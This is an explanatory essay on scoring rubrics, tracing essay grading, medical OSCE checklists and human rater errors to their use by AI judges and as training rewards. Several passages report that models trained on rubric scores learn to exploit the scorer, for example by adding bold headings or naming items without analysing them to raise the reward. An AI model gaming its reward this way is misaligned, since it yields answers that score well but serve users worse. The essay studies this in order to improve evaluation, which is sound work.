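# What essay scoring teaches about rubrics for AI judges

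## How essays and AI answers are scored with rubrics

A rubric is a written guide to what a scorer should look for in a piece of work and how to turn that into a score. Examination boards write rubrics for the teachers who mark essays. AI developers now write them for language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, which use them to grade the answers of other models. Neither kind of work has an answer key. Many different essays deserve full marks, as do many different replies to a question about a sick child, and two competent readers can disagree about the score for any one of them. Researchers call the person or model that assigns the scores a rater.

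Much of the interest in automated scoring comes from the volume of essays. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, and each wrote two essays (Zhang, 2013, *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*). Scoring those 1.3 million essays required recruiting, training, certifying and monitoring human readers. Developers who train a language model on graded answers have a similar problem, because training uses up scores far faster than human readers could supply them.

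### A small rubric at work

Suppose a teacher sets this task: "Should the town library open on Sundays? Argue your case in a few sentences." The rubric has four criteria, which the rater judges separately, each worth up to two points.

| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The writer takes none | The reader has to guess it | The writer states it outright |
| Support | No reason | A bare reason | A reason with a fact or example behind it |
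| Other side | The writer ignores it | The writer mentions an objection | The writer answers an objection |
| Language | Hard to follow | Errors slow the reader down | Few errors or none |

One pupil hands in the following:

> The library should open on Sundays. Lots of people work Monday to Saturday, and my mother, who is a nurse, has not been inside it since March. Some people say it would cost too much. It would also be somewhere warm to go in winter.

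Analytic scoring means scoring each criterion separately and then combining the scores. The position is clear, so it gets 2. The nurse is an example, so support also gets 2. The cost objection is raised but not answered, so the treatment of the other side gets 1. The language is fine, so it gets 2. The total is 7 out of 8.

Adding up the scores requires deciding how much each one counts. If the teacher thinks support matters most and counts it double, the pupil gets 9 out of 10. If the teacher doubles the other side instead, the same pupil gets 8 out of 10, even though the judgements about the writing are the same.

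Holistic scoring gives one score for the overall impression. A holistic rubric for the same task might have four levels: 4 for a persuasive case that deals with the other side, 3 for a clear case with a gap in it, 2 for a position with thin support, and 1 for no case at all. The library answer gets a 3 because it leaves the point about cost unanswered. A holistic rater can consider things the four criteria leave out, such as the last sentence feeling tacked on. But a pupil who sees only the 3 can't tell that the point about cost was the problem, and an examiner can't tell from the scores alone why two raters disagreed.

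### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if the assessment were repeated. *Automated Essay Scoring*, Blood's review of the field, distinguishes a single rater's consistency from agreement between raters, and notes that testing programmes usually have at least two people score each essay for this reason. Reliability can also refer to whether the same pupil would get the same score for another essay a month later. Researchers mostly report reliability as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores line up perfectly and about 0 when one set doesn't help predict the other.

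Validity depends on whether a score supports what people do with it. *High Stakes* (1999), a National Research Council report on testing in American schools, asks whether a test measures what it purports to measure and whether people draw appropriate conclusions from the results. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the GRE, emphasised the second question more than most. In *Validity* (1987), he argued that there is only one kind of validity and that establishing it takes several lines of evidence. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he located validity in the meaning people attach to a score and the actions that follow, and denied that it is a property of the test itself. On this view, the library rubric can only be judged valid or invalid for a particular purpose. A score of seven out of eight may be good enough for choosing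 next week's lesson but would be absurd as grounds for a university place.

A score can be quite reliable and still useless. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ellis Page began building a program at the University of Connecticut to score essays. His *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) lists thirty things the program counted in school essays, including average sentence length. When the same pupils wrote a second essay about a month later, their average sentence lengths in the two essays correlated at .63, and only one of the thirty measures was more stable. But the correlation between average sentence length and teachers' judgments of essay quality was only .04. Grading by sentence length would therefore produce fairly consistent grades that had almost nothing to do with how good the essays were.

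Human raters can show a milder version of this. Blood recounts a study by Shi in which native and non-native speakers of English gave similar scores to English essays at a Chinese university. The native speakers' reasons focused more on content and language, while the non-native speakers' focused more on organisation and length. These reasons were self-reported and may not be what determined the scores, but they are enough to show that raters can agree on a score without agreeing on what it represents.

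### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Testers call the quality they want to measure, such as writing ability or medical accuracy, a construct. Messick described two major threats to a score's validity as a measure of a construct.

Construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences between scores that comes from something other than the construct. It can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge with passages so hard to read that poor readers lose marks on material they know. His examples of irrelevant easiness include a reading test whose passage some candidates already know well. The library task could easily have the same fault. A pupil whose town has just spent a month arguing about library hours comes with the arguments ready, and may outscore an equally good writer who has never thought about libraries.

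Suppose two AI models give identical advice about a child's fever, one in plain paragraphs and the other under bold headings. If the second gets a higher score for medical accuracy, the extra points came from the layout. Messick called this kind of contamination "excess reliable variance." It is reliable because two raters who both favor headings will agree closely, so scoring the answers again will not expose the problem.

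Construct underrepresentation is the opposite fault, in which a test or rubric is too narrow to cover important parts of the construct. No criterion in the library rubric concerns truth, so the pupil's answer would still score 7 if its claims about their mother were false. Four sentences also can't show whether someone can plan and revise a long argument. Suppose a rubric for the fever question checks whether an answer gives a safe dose of a suitable medicine, lists the warning signs and explains when to call a doctor. An answer could meet all three criteria and then suggest adding aspirin, which doctors avoid giving to feverish children because of a rare but dangerous reaction. It would still get full marks, because no criterion covers harmful additions.

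Both faults can affect the same score. The line between relevant and irrelevant is also less firm than these examples suggest, because it depends on what the score is meant to measure. One has to specify that before calling a scoring pattern a bias. Messick gave the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might well count as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the construct in a test of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power." The bold headings are a similar case. They are irrelevant to medical accuracy, but a frightened parent might find the answer more useful with them, and if the score is meant to measure usefulness, some of those extra points were deserved.

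### Page's trins and proxes

Page had to score writing quality with a machine that could not understand a sentence. His solution, which *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005) dates to 1966, used two terms he coined. A trin is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as the aptness of word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that approximates the trin or correlates with it. For word choice, Page's prox was the proportion of uncommon words, which the program found by checking each word against a list of common ones.

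At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by high-school pupils, and clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. The program then counted its thirty proxes, among them commas, dashes, prepositions, spelling errors and average word length. Multiple regression, a statistical method, set the weight for each prox so that the weighted total came as close as possible to the teachers' scores. The result resembles an analytic rubric with thirty unusual criteria, whose weights came from the data rather than from anyone's view of good writing. Essay length and variation in word length had the largest weights.

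The program's scores correlated at .71 with the teachers' judgements, which was surprisingly high. In a stricter trial, Page fitted the weights on one batch of essays and applied them to essays by other pupils. He then printed the correlations among five judges, one of them the computer, and challenged readers to pick it out. All ten correlations lay between .44 and .61. This is impressive, but it also means that the teachers agreed with one another only moderately, so a program did not have to be very good to pass for one of them.

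Critics had told Page that a machine might be able to judge spelling and punctuation but would fail at originality. So Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, including creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same thirty counts predicted the creativity ratings at .71, slightly better than they predicted mechanics (.69). Page concluded that the difficulty with creativity came from the human ratings, which were less reliable for it than for the other traits.

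Page's figures can also be read less favorably, because comma counts and word lengths don't measure creativity itself. Among those pupils, the ones whom teachers found creative also tended to write in ways that the counts picked up, and the correlation holds only as long as that remains true. Page himself wrote that his programs had largely ignored order and sequence, so shuffling the sentences of a good essay would leave nearly all of the counts unchanged.

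The program also measured essay quality only indirectly, because it was designed to predict teachers' ratings, which are themselves a stand-in for how good an essay is.

### Essay scorers and AI judges

An automated essay scorer is software that predicts the score a human rater would give an essay. Bennett and Ben-Simon describe how developers build most of these systems, which is still broadly Page's method. Human readers grade up to several hundred sample essays, and software finds the features and weights that best predict those grades. The developers then check the resulting model on a second set of graded essays before using it to score new ones. In some systems, the developers choose a handful of features by hand, based on what they think good writing consists of. IntelliMetric, a commercial program, extracted about 400 features from the sample essays and used statistics to determine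 which ones predicted the grades. Later scorers learn their features directly from the text.

Such programs often match a human rater about as well as another human would, and sometimes better. In a 1995 trial of Page's program on essays from a test for teachers, human ratings correlated with one another at .65 on average and with the computer's at .74. Bennett and Ben-Simon call high agreement desirable and perhaps necessary, but not sufficient, and their own experiment suggests why. They asked two committees of writing experts to set the weights for a scoring program, and showed only the first committee the weights that regression had produced. Scores from the second committee's weights ran lower than the human scores and matched them exactly far less often. Perhaps experts are bad at setting weights. Or perhaps the human raters had been rewarding something other than what experts consider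 good writing, and the program that agreed best with them had learned to reward it too. Agreement figures don't show which explanation is right. Zhang makes the related point that a scorer developed from human grades can inherit the graders' biases.

An AI judge is a language model used to grade or compare the outputs of models or people. The user puts the question, the answer and the rubric into the prompt (the model's input text), and the model returns a score, often with reasons. The user doesn't need to collect several hundred graded answers first. Some developers train models specifically for grading, such as Prometheus, which was trained on score rubrics written for the purpose, but even these models receive the criteria for a particular task as text. Users can therefore change what an AI judge is supposed to reward by editing a sentence in the rubric, whereas developers have to refit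 an essay scorer to change what it rewards.

AI judges can also be given a much wider range of criteria than earlier scoring systems. Zhang wrote in 2013 that the systems of the day could not directly assess argument or critical thinking and were poorly suited to checking whether a claim was true. A rubric for an AI judge can include criteria for all three, and a strong model will often apply them sensibly.

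One advantage of the old programs over AI judges is that they gave the same essay the same score every time. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that the rubric's phrasing, formatting and the form in which the model must reply can all affect an AI judge's score. Even the same prompt may produce different scores when run twice, depending on the settings.

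Anyone could print the thirty weights in Page's program and see at the top essay length, a prox, or measurable stand-in for quality. A rubric for an AI judge instead describes the trin, the quality itself, in plain English, such as "a reason with a fact or example behind it". The model may score that quality, or it may respond to length or a confident tone, and there is no table of weights to show which. Zhang made reasonable transparency about how the scores arise one of three conditions for letting a machine be the only scorer in a high-stakes test. It is hard to see how a language model's verdict currently meets that condition.

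### From a rubric score to a ranking or a reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. When the tasks have no answer key, developers can score the answers with a rubric. Each model answers every task, an AI judge scores each answer criterion by criterion, and the benchmark's software converts the points into a fraction of the maximum and averages over the tasks. FLASK, one of the frameworks that Shan and Shao cover, works in a similar way and divides the evaluation into fine-grained skills. Averaging discards much of the detail in the scores. If one model wrote the library answer, for 7 points out of 8, and then earned 4 out of 8 on a second task, its average would be 0.69. A model that earned 6 and 5 would have the same average for quite different work.

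Rubrics are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In rubric-based training, the reward is an AI judge's rubric score, commonly a weighted sum of the scores on the criteria. Shan and Shao describe dozens of variants. RaR, a method from Gunjal and colleagues, uses a separate rubric for each prompt. Mu and colleagues used short natural-language rules as rewards to make a model's behaviour safer and easier to control. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses one fixed set of principles for all prompts.

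Validity depends on use, so a score that is good enough for ranking models may fail as a reward for training them. Testing organisations have long made such distinctions. By 2013 ETS let its scoring program, e-rater, grade practice essays alone. In the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, it combined the program's score with a human one, and in the GRE it used the program only to check the human rater. An AI judge that favours bold headings will put a few models in the wrong order on a benchmark. If its scores are used as a reward, the model will learn to write bold headings, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score, and the effect builds up over thousands of rounds. Messick counted the unintended consequences of testing as evidence about what a score means. By that standard, checking whether a rubric score is valid as a reward includes looking at how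 the model writes after training on it.

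## Checklists against overall judgement, from medical examinations to AI benchmarks

Medical schools have spent decades comparing two ways of marking the same performance. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through a series of stations while examiners watch. They might interview an actor playing a patient at one station and stitch a wound on a model at the next. Some examiners tick off actions on a checklist, such as "asks about allergies". Others use a global rating scale to judge how well the candidate did. The checklist is the simplest form of analytic scoring. The global scale is closer to holistic scoring, although many versions ask for a few broad judgements, on qualities such as organisation or rapport, instead of one.

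Checklists look like a safer choice than overall judgement because two examiners should find it easier to agree on whether a candidate asked about allergies than on whether she is any good.

### When experienced doctors lose marks

In a study published in 1998, Regehr and colleagues compared checklists with global scales in a surgical examination. Fifty-three general surgery residents, with one to six years of postgraduate training, performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. At each station, one qualified surgeon filled in a checklist for the task and then a global scale, while another used only the global scale. The researchers measured how consistent the scores were across stations with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the stations agree. Alpha was .79 for the checklist, .85 for the global scale alone and .89 for the global scale that followed a checklist.

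The global ratings also predicted the residents' level of training better than the checklists did. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in level of training, and adding the global ratings raised that to 71%. The researchers found much the same pattern when they predicted independent evaluations of the finished operations. The surgeons may have marked residents according to how senior they seemed, but that makes the second result harder to explain than the first.

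*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each participant interviewed two standardised patients for fifteen minutes. The physicians scored highest on the global ratings but lower than both the residents and the clerks on the checklist.

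The usual explanation is that an experienced doctor reaches the diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, while a student who isn't sure what matters asks about everything and so gets credit for more items on the checklist. *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002) describes how the same group later filmed clerks, residents and physicians at work to find out how experts interview differently.

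In Page's terms, the ticks were a prox for clinical skill. Among beginners it is probably a decent one, since students who know more medicine think of more questions to ask. It fails among more expert doctors, whose skill lies partly in what they leave out. An examiner could add an item for avoiding needless questions, but that item is hard to write without knowing in advance which questions a good doctor will find needless.

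Later research was more favourable to checklists. A systematic review covered 45 studies of simulated surgery, resuscitation and similar tasks up to early 2013. It found that raters agreed with one another about equally well using checklists and global scales, with pooled reliabilities of .81 and .78. Checklists also separated more experienced trainees from less experienced ones better than the earlier papers had suggested. Global scales were still more consistent across stations, at .80 against .69. Candidates who did well on one kind of score usually did well on the other, with a correlation of .76.

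That average covers some very different checklists. In the emergency-care course that *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* examined, checklist scores correlated with global ratings at only .19. The global ratings had a modest but significant correlation with a written knowledge test (.27), while the checklist scores did not correlate significantly with it. By contrast, *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, which used simulated emergencies in children, found that the two instruments performed similarly. Raters agreed at above .9 with either one, and both sets of scores rose slightly with training.

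The type of checklist item may explain some of the difference. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound, using a checklist with each item graded from one to five. The scores did separate levels of expertise, and the paper suggests the graded items as a possible reason, since most earlier checklists had allowed only a tick or a blank. Grading each item lets the examiner give credit for doing something well, as a global scale also does in part. The physicians' low marks in 1999 therefore seem to reflect a risk of ticking off actions and shouldn't count against analytic scoring in general.

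### The case for each method

*Autorubric* (2026), which presents software for grading with AI judges, gives several reasons to score criteria separately. Separate scores can show where a response is weak, which a single score can't. They let the developer calculate how well raters agree on each criterion and find the unreliable ones. Separate scoring may also reduce halo, in which one impression influences every score.

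Averaging separate judgements can also reduce error. If a rater makes nine judgements of equal weight, and their errors are independent and of similar size, the error in the average is about a third of the error in a single judgement. But if the rater dislikes the candidate's manner and marks the candidate down on all nine, the errors are not independent, and averaging won't remove the bias.

*Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* points out that OSCE checklists often fail to capture why a candidate did badly. A blank beside "asks about allergies" could mean that the candidate had never learnt to ask, forgot, or ran out of time, and a teacher would respond differently to each.

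The best argument for holistic scoring is that the rubric's author doesn't have to foresee the efficient interview, or the essay that is better for breaking the expected structure. Holistic scoring also avoids the difficult job of choosing checklist items and their weights. Doctors who devise checklists often disagree about both, according to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*. But those disagreements remain under holistic scoring, because each examiner decides what to count and how much, and nobody else can see those decisions.

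*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared how closely language models matched human scores on three collections of essays. Agreement was highest on ASAP 2.0, where each essay has one overall score. The other two collections use analytic scores, which rate each criterion separately, and the models did better on DREsS than on ELLIPSE, where they had to give six scores. The collections have different essays and different human raters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scoring method. The results on prompting are more useful. For one overall score, the models did better with a detailed description of what to look for, while for separate criteria a few keywords usually worked better than full guidelines. This may be because a model can infer most of what it needs from the name of a criterion, whereas "overall quality" is open to many interpretations.

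### HealthBench

AI developers have mostly been moving towards analytic scoring. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the shift to a desire to diagnose specific weaknesses.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large analytic rubric for medical advice that covers 5,000 clinical conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of clinician-written criteria as 48,000, nearly ten per conversation. An AI judge applies the criteria, and its verdicts give each model an overall score and scores on five broader axes. Some criteria apply to only one conversation, while others, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral, reflect a consensus among physicians about situations that recur.

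An OSCE checklist also has to fit its task, and the work of writing a new one for every station is a recognised drawback of the method. HealthBench required thousands of such checklists. Gunjal and colleagues offer some evidence that the effort is worthwhile, at least for training. A model they trained with the same four generic criteria for every question, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than models trained with a rubric for each question.

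AI judges can be about as reliable as experts at deciding whether an answer meets a single criterion. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning with expert-written rubrics, two experts and several AI judges marked which criteria the answers to 101 tasks met. The experts agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of .59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at .61 and o4-mini at .60, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only .54.

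Every one of those verdicts can be right and the total can still put the worse answer first.

### Two answers to a worried parent

Suppose a parent writes, "My six-week-old has a temperature of 38.5. What should I do?" At that age a fever needs urgent medical attention, even if the baby seems well. Answer A, in two sentences, tells the parent to have the baby seen now and to give no medicine unless a doctor says so. Answer B is a full page of sensible, kind advice that ends by suggesting the parent wait and see overnight.

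The rubric below is invented, but its weights are those Gunjal and colleagues gave their four categories of criteria. They word each "pitfall" criterion so that a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help now (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids suggesting medicine without a doctor's advice (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
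| Explains how to take the temperature properly (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Lists warning signs such as trouble breathing (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to keep the baby feeding (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges the parent's worry (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Weighted sum, out of 4.3 | | 1.9 | 3.3 |

Dividing by the maximum gives .44 for A and .77 for B. A judge who gives one overall rating from the same rubric might well give A seven out of ten and B three, because good advice about thermometers can't make up for a night's delay. In their own instructions for writing medical rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues define an essential criterion as one without which "the response is invalid". In a weighted sum, a response that misses it loses 1.0 out of 4.3 points.

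A heavier weight on the essential criterion would let A win, but how heavy it must be depends on how many other criteria are on the list. In this example, the weight would have to be more than 2.4. If the rubric's author then added two more "important" criteria that only B meets, it would have to be more than 3.8.

The overall rating can also mislead, because a judge impressed by B's length and warmth might give it an eight and overlook the problem that the "No" in the table's first row makes hard to miss.

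### Who should do the adding up

Gunjal and colleagues tested both approaches as rewards for training. A language model wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer, for about 20,000 medical questions and as many scientific ones. In what they call explicit aggregation, an AI judge decides each criterion separately, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight. This is the calculation in the table. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the question, the answer and the whole rubric, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

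The single rating produced the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues write that fixed weighted sums offer more control but may be "brittle". The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, compares the single rating with a judge that had no rubric, not with a fixed weighted sum. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and the final test, so some of the gain could reflect that model's preferences.

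AI judges of various sizes were asked to tell a clinician-approved answer from a deliberately worsened copy. Every one did better with the rubric than without it, and the smallest judges improved most. Overall judgement seems to benefit from seeing a list of criteria, even when nobody adds up a score from it. Weighting the criteria mattered less. In one set of training runs, a model scored 37.2% on HealthBench questions when the rubrics had importance labels and 38.8% when they didn't.

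*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is a cleaner test because it kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how it converted them into a reward. The researchers trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions. Besides the weighted sum and the single overall score, they tried sorting the criteria into groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. They then scored the trained models on the two kinds of HealthBench criteria. The figures are averages over three training runs.

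| How the criteria became a reward | Physicians' consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The overall score did better than the sum on both measures, although all three trained models fell well below the untrained model's 54.1 on the consensus criteria. The paper's explanation is that a sum lets criteria compensate for one another, as they did for answer B. To check this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Merely naming an item did not raise the reward under the grouped criteria.

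Grouping criteria helps only partly. Suppose the first two criteria in the fever rubric form one group and the other four form another. Answer B then loses the points for avoiding medicine because it failed the other criterion in that group, and its score drops from .77 to .56. That is still higher than A's .44, because the rubric still adds the group scores together.

These results are a good reason to doubt the weighted sum as a default for medical advice, but they are weaker evidence for using overall judgement everywhere. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the scoring instead of clinicians. Overall scoring also beat the sum in dialogue, but in science neither overall scoring nor grouping recovered more than 3.2 points of what the sum had lost. The scientific criteria asked for real derivations, and the paper suggests that a judge given a long list of such criteria at once has too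 much to check.

### Designs in between

Many AI benchmarks mix the two methods. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a mode in which the judge sees one criterion at a time with one in which it reads the whole rubric but still returns a verdict on each criterion. The second mode combines holistic reading with analytic scoring, but it risks a halo effect, so the paper uses the first as its main method. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, also asks for all the verdicts at once, which is cheaper. It then pools the verdicts across the benchmark, so a question with twelve criteria counts three times as much as one with four, whether or not anyone decided it should.

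Splitting a rubric into finer criteria doesn't reliably make judges more consistent either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), presenting the rubric as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered the agreement between AI judges, from .375 to .358 on HealthBench and from .577 to .556 on SummEval, a test set of summaries.

Criteria with equal weights may still have unequal influence on the total score. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges whose score for each criterion reflects confidence as well as a verdict. The score is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes" divided by its probability of "No". Suppose that for "gives the dose in milligrams" the average score is 20 points higher when an answer meets the criterion than when it doesn't, and that for "explains the risk clearly" the gap is only 4. With equal weights, meeting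 the first criterion raises the average of the two scores by 10 points and meeting the second raises it by 2, so the dose has five times the influence even though the developer considers the criteria equally important.

Fan and colleagues tried the natural remedy of rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gap, but this made the rankings worse. With one judge, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion. Reducing each score to yes or no lowered the share to 31.4%, since it discards the judge's confidence and produces many ties. Fan and colleagues define the right order by the number of criteria met, so their experiment can show that adding up scores fails to reproduce that order, but it can't show whether counting criteria is a good way to rank answers.

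Requiring answers to pass every criterion also prevents strengths elsewhere from offsetting a serious failure. This fits the fever question, but errors accumulate quickly. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) calculates that if each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and the mistakes are independent, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of good answers pass all ten. In the paper's test, a short hand-written checklist passed at least 95.8% of correct reports, while a longer machine-generated one passed at most 4.2%.

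Removing the rubric entirely made the judges too lenient. All three Claude models in the test were asked only for a free-form verdict, with no instruction to check for completeness. They passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that had missed a finding.

In *EuroExec* (2026), human experts evaluated AI answers to executive decision tasks with both a rubric score, which reflected their subjective impression, and a checklist drawn up by the person who wrote the question. The two measures agreed at a Kendall tau of .68, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement between evaluators was much lower, at .35 for the rubric score and .43 for the checklist. The checklist brought the experts a little closer together, but the results seem to have depended more on who was judging than on which method they used.

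## Severity, halo and central tendency in human raters

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) wanted to find out why educated people disagree about student writing when nobody controls the grading. They had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability, and they did not try to make the readers grade alike. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives, and they had nine grades to choose from.

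Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between readers was .31, well below the .44 to .61 in Page's trial.

The first of these figures makes the disagreement seem worse than it is. With 53 people grading each paper, two or three eccentric readers are enough to add grades at the ends of the scale. The correlation better reflects how closely two ordinary readers agree, and it is low, but it does show some agreement. If .31 is typical of any two readers, a standard formula for averaged scores (Spearman-Brown) predicts that the average grades from two such panels of 53 would correlate at about .96, compared with only .47 for panels of two.

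The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together, and found five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had earlier found a large general factor among 20 readers of 38 essays, but only three weak groups, which they thought might be due to chance.

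The schools of thought did not simply follow the readers' professions. Readers in each of the other fields, such as law, agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with others in their own field. Perhaps the English teachers' grades reflected more of what all the readers valued.

More than half of the variation in grades came from neither the common core nor any school. Diederich and colleagues attributed it to random error or to individual readers' preferences. A reader who always marks down sentimental endings is being consistent, but random error could lead the same reader to give a paper a 3 before lunch and a 6 after it. Telling the two apart would require the same readers to grade the same papers again.

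### Strict and lenient raters

Correlation doesn't depend on how high the grades are overall. If one reader grades every paper two grades lower than another does, their grades still correlate perfectly. So strictness can't explain the .31 correlation, and the readers must have ranked the papers differently.

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters give the same work, and leniency is the opposite. Both terms come from personnel psychology, where supervisors rate employees. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from that field and found three ways of detecting severity, which can give different answers.

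Most researchers measured severity and leniency by comparing the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. Suppose four teachers score the same essays from 0 to 8, and their averages are 6, 6, 2 and 2. The overall average is 4, the midpoint, so this method detects no severity or leniency. A second method is to test whether the raters' averages differ from one another by more than chance would produce. This would detect the problem here, but not if all four teachers averaged 7, because they would be equally generous. A third method is to check whether scores bunch at one end of the scale with a tail towards the other.

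High ratings can reflect good work rather than a lenient rater. Saal and colleagues point out that an employer who selects and trains staff well should expect ratings above the midpoint. The same is true of a teacher with a strong class. Comparing raters with one another avoids this problem only if they score the same essays or are assigned essays at random. Otherwise, a teacher with a low average may just have received weaker essays.

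Some definitions go further and call a rater severe when their scores are lower than the work deserves. That requires knowing the true score, a standard that Lumsden, a critic of test theory, called an "eye-of-God-reality". In practice, researchers compare a rater's scores with those of other raters or with a set of agreed scores, so a rater who looks severe may be the only one applying the rubric correctly.

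### Overuse of the middle

A rater shows central tendency by overusing the middle of the scale. A 1922 article called an early version of this the "fear of making distinctions". Zhang lists a closely related effect, scale shrinkage, in which raters don't use the extreme categories.

Saal and colleagues distinguish central tendency from restriction of range, in which scores cluster at any point on the scale. A teacher who gives nearly everyone 7 out of 8 restricts the range without favouring the middle. This does as much harm as giving everyone a 4, since neither set of scores helps identify the better essays.

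The usual check for central tendency starts with the standard deviation, which measures how spread out a rater's scores are. A small standard deviation indicates restricted range, and the average then shows whether the scores cluster in the middle of the scale. An average near the midpoint means little by itself, because on a scale from 0 to 8, half 0s and half 8s also average 4. A narrow spread can be correct if the essays are similar. One way to find out is to have other raters score the same essays and see whether their scores are more spread out.

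### Halo and its imitators

Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression, or the score for one criterion, influences the scores for other criteria. The classic description is Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). In a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations, estimates of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability correlated very highly, and about equally for every pair of traits. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as rather good or rather inferior in general, and that this feeling affected their judgements of the separate traits.

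Thorndike found the same pattern in three other raters, whose ratings of physique correlated on average at .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. He called such correlations "too high and too even". *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, repeats his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. This judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character.

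We can call a correlation too high only if we have some idea of how high it should be. The figure for physique is the most persuasive of these, because it is hard to see why the more intelligent cadets should be so much better built. The figure for leadership is weaker evidence, since intelligence may well help people lead.

Halo is hard to detect in essay scores mainly because a correlation between the scores for two qualities can come from either the pupils or the rater. In the library rubric, pupils who read a lot will probably do well on both support and language. If the two qualities correlate at .5 among the pupils in a class, a perfect rater's scores will also correlate at .5. In another class, where the qualities are unrelated, a rater who scores everything by overall impression could produce the same correlation.

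Random error complicates this further because it lowers observed correlations. If the scores for each criterion have a reliability of .7 and their errors are independent, a true correlation of .5 will appear as .35. An observed correlation of .5 might contain a good deal of halo, even though it matches the true figure.

The other common indices have similar problems. A rater who gives an essay nearly the same score on every criterion may be showing halo, or the essay may be equally good on all of them. Some researchers also count it as halo when one rater scores an essay higher than the other raters do on every criterion, but that rater may have noticed a real strength that runs through the whole essay.

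Two related errors also make criterion scores too similar. In the first, which Newcomb called the logical error in 1931, raters assume that certain traits belong together. A teacher might take good organisation as a sign of good argument, for example. The second involves the layout of the rating form. In 1949 Stockford and Bissell reported that two traits seemed to correlate more strongly when they were closer together on the form. Raters may make either error without having a strong overall impression of the person or essay.

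Saal and colleagues describe the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between a weak and a strong kind of halo. In the weak kind, the rater relies on a general impression when unsure of a score. A teacher who can't decide whether the story about the nurse supports the argument for Sunday opening gives a fluent pupil the benefit of the doubt. In the strong kind, the impression changes a score that the rater had enough information to judge independently. Only an experiment can demonstrate the strong kind. A researcher could, for instance, correct the spelling in half the copies of an essay and see whether those copies score higher for support, even though the reasons and examples are identical.

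### When the choice of index decides the result

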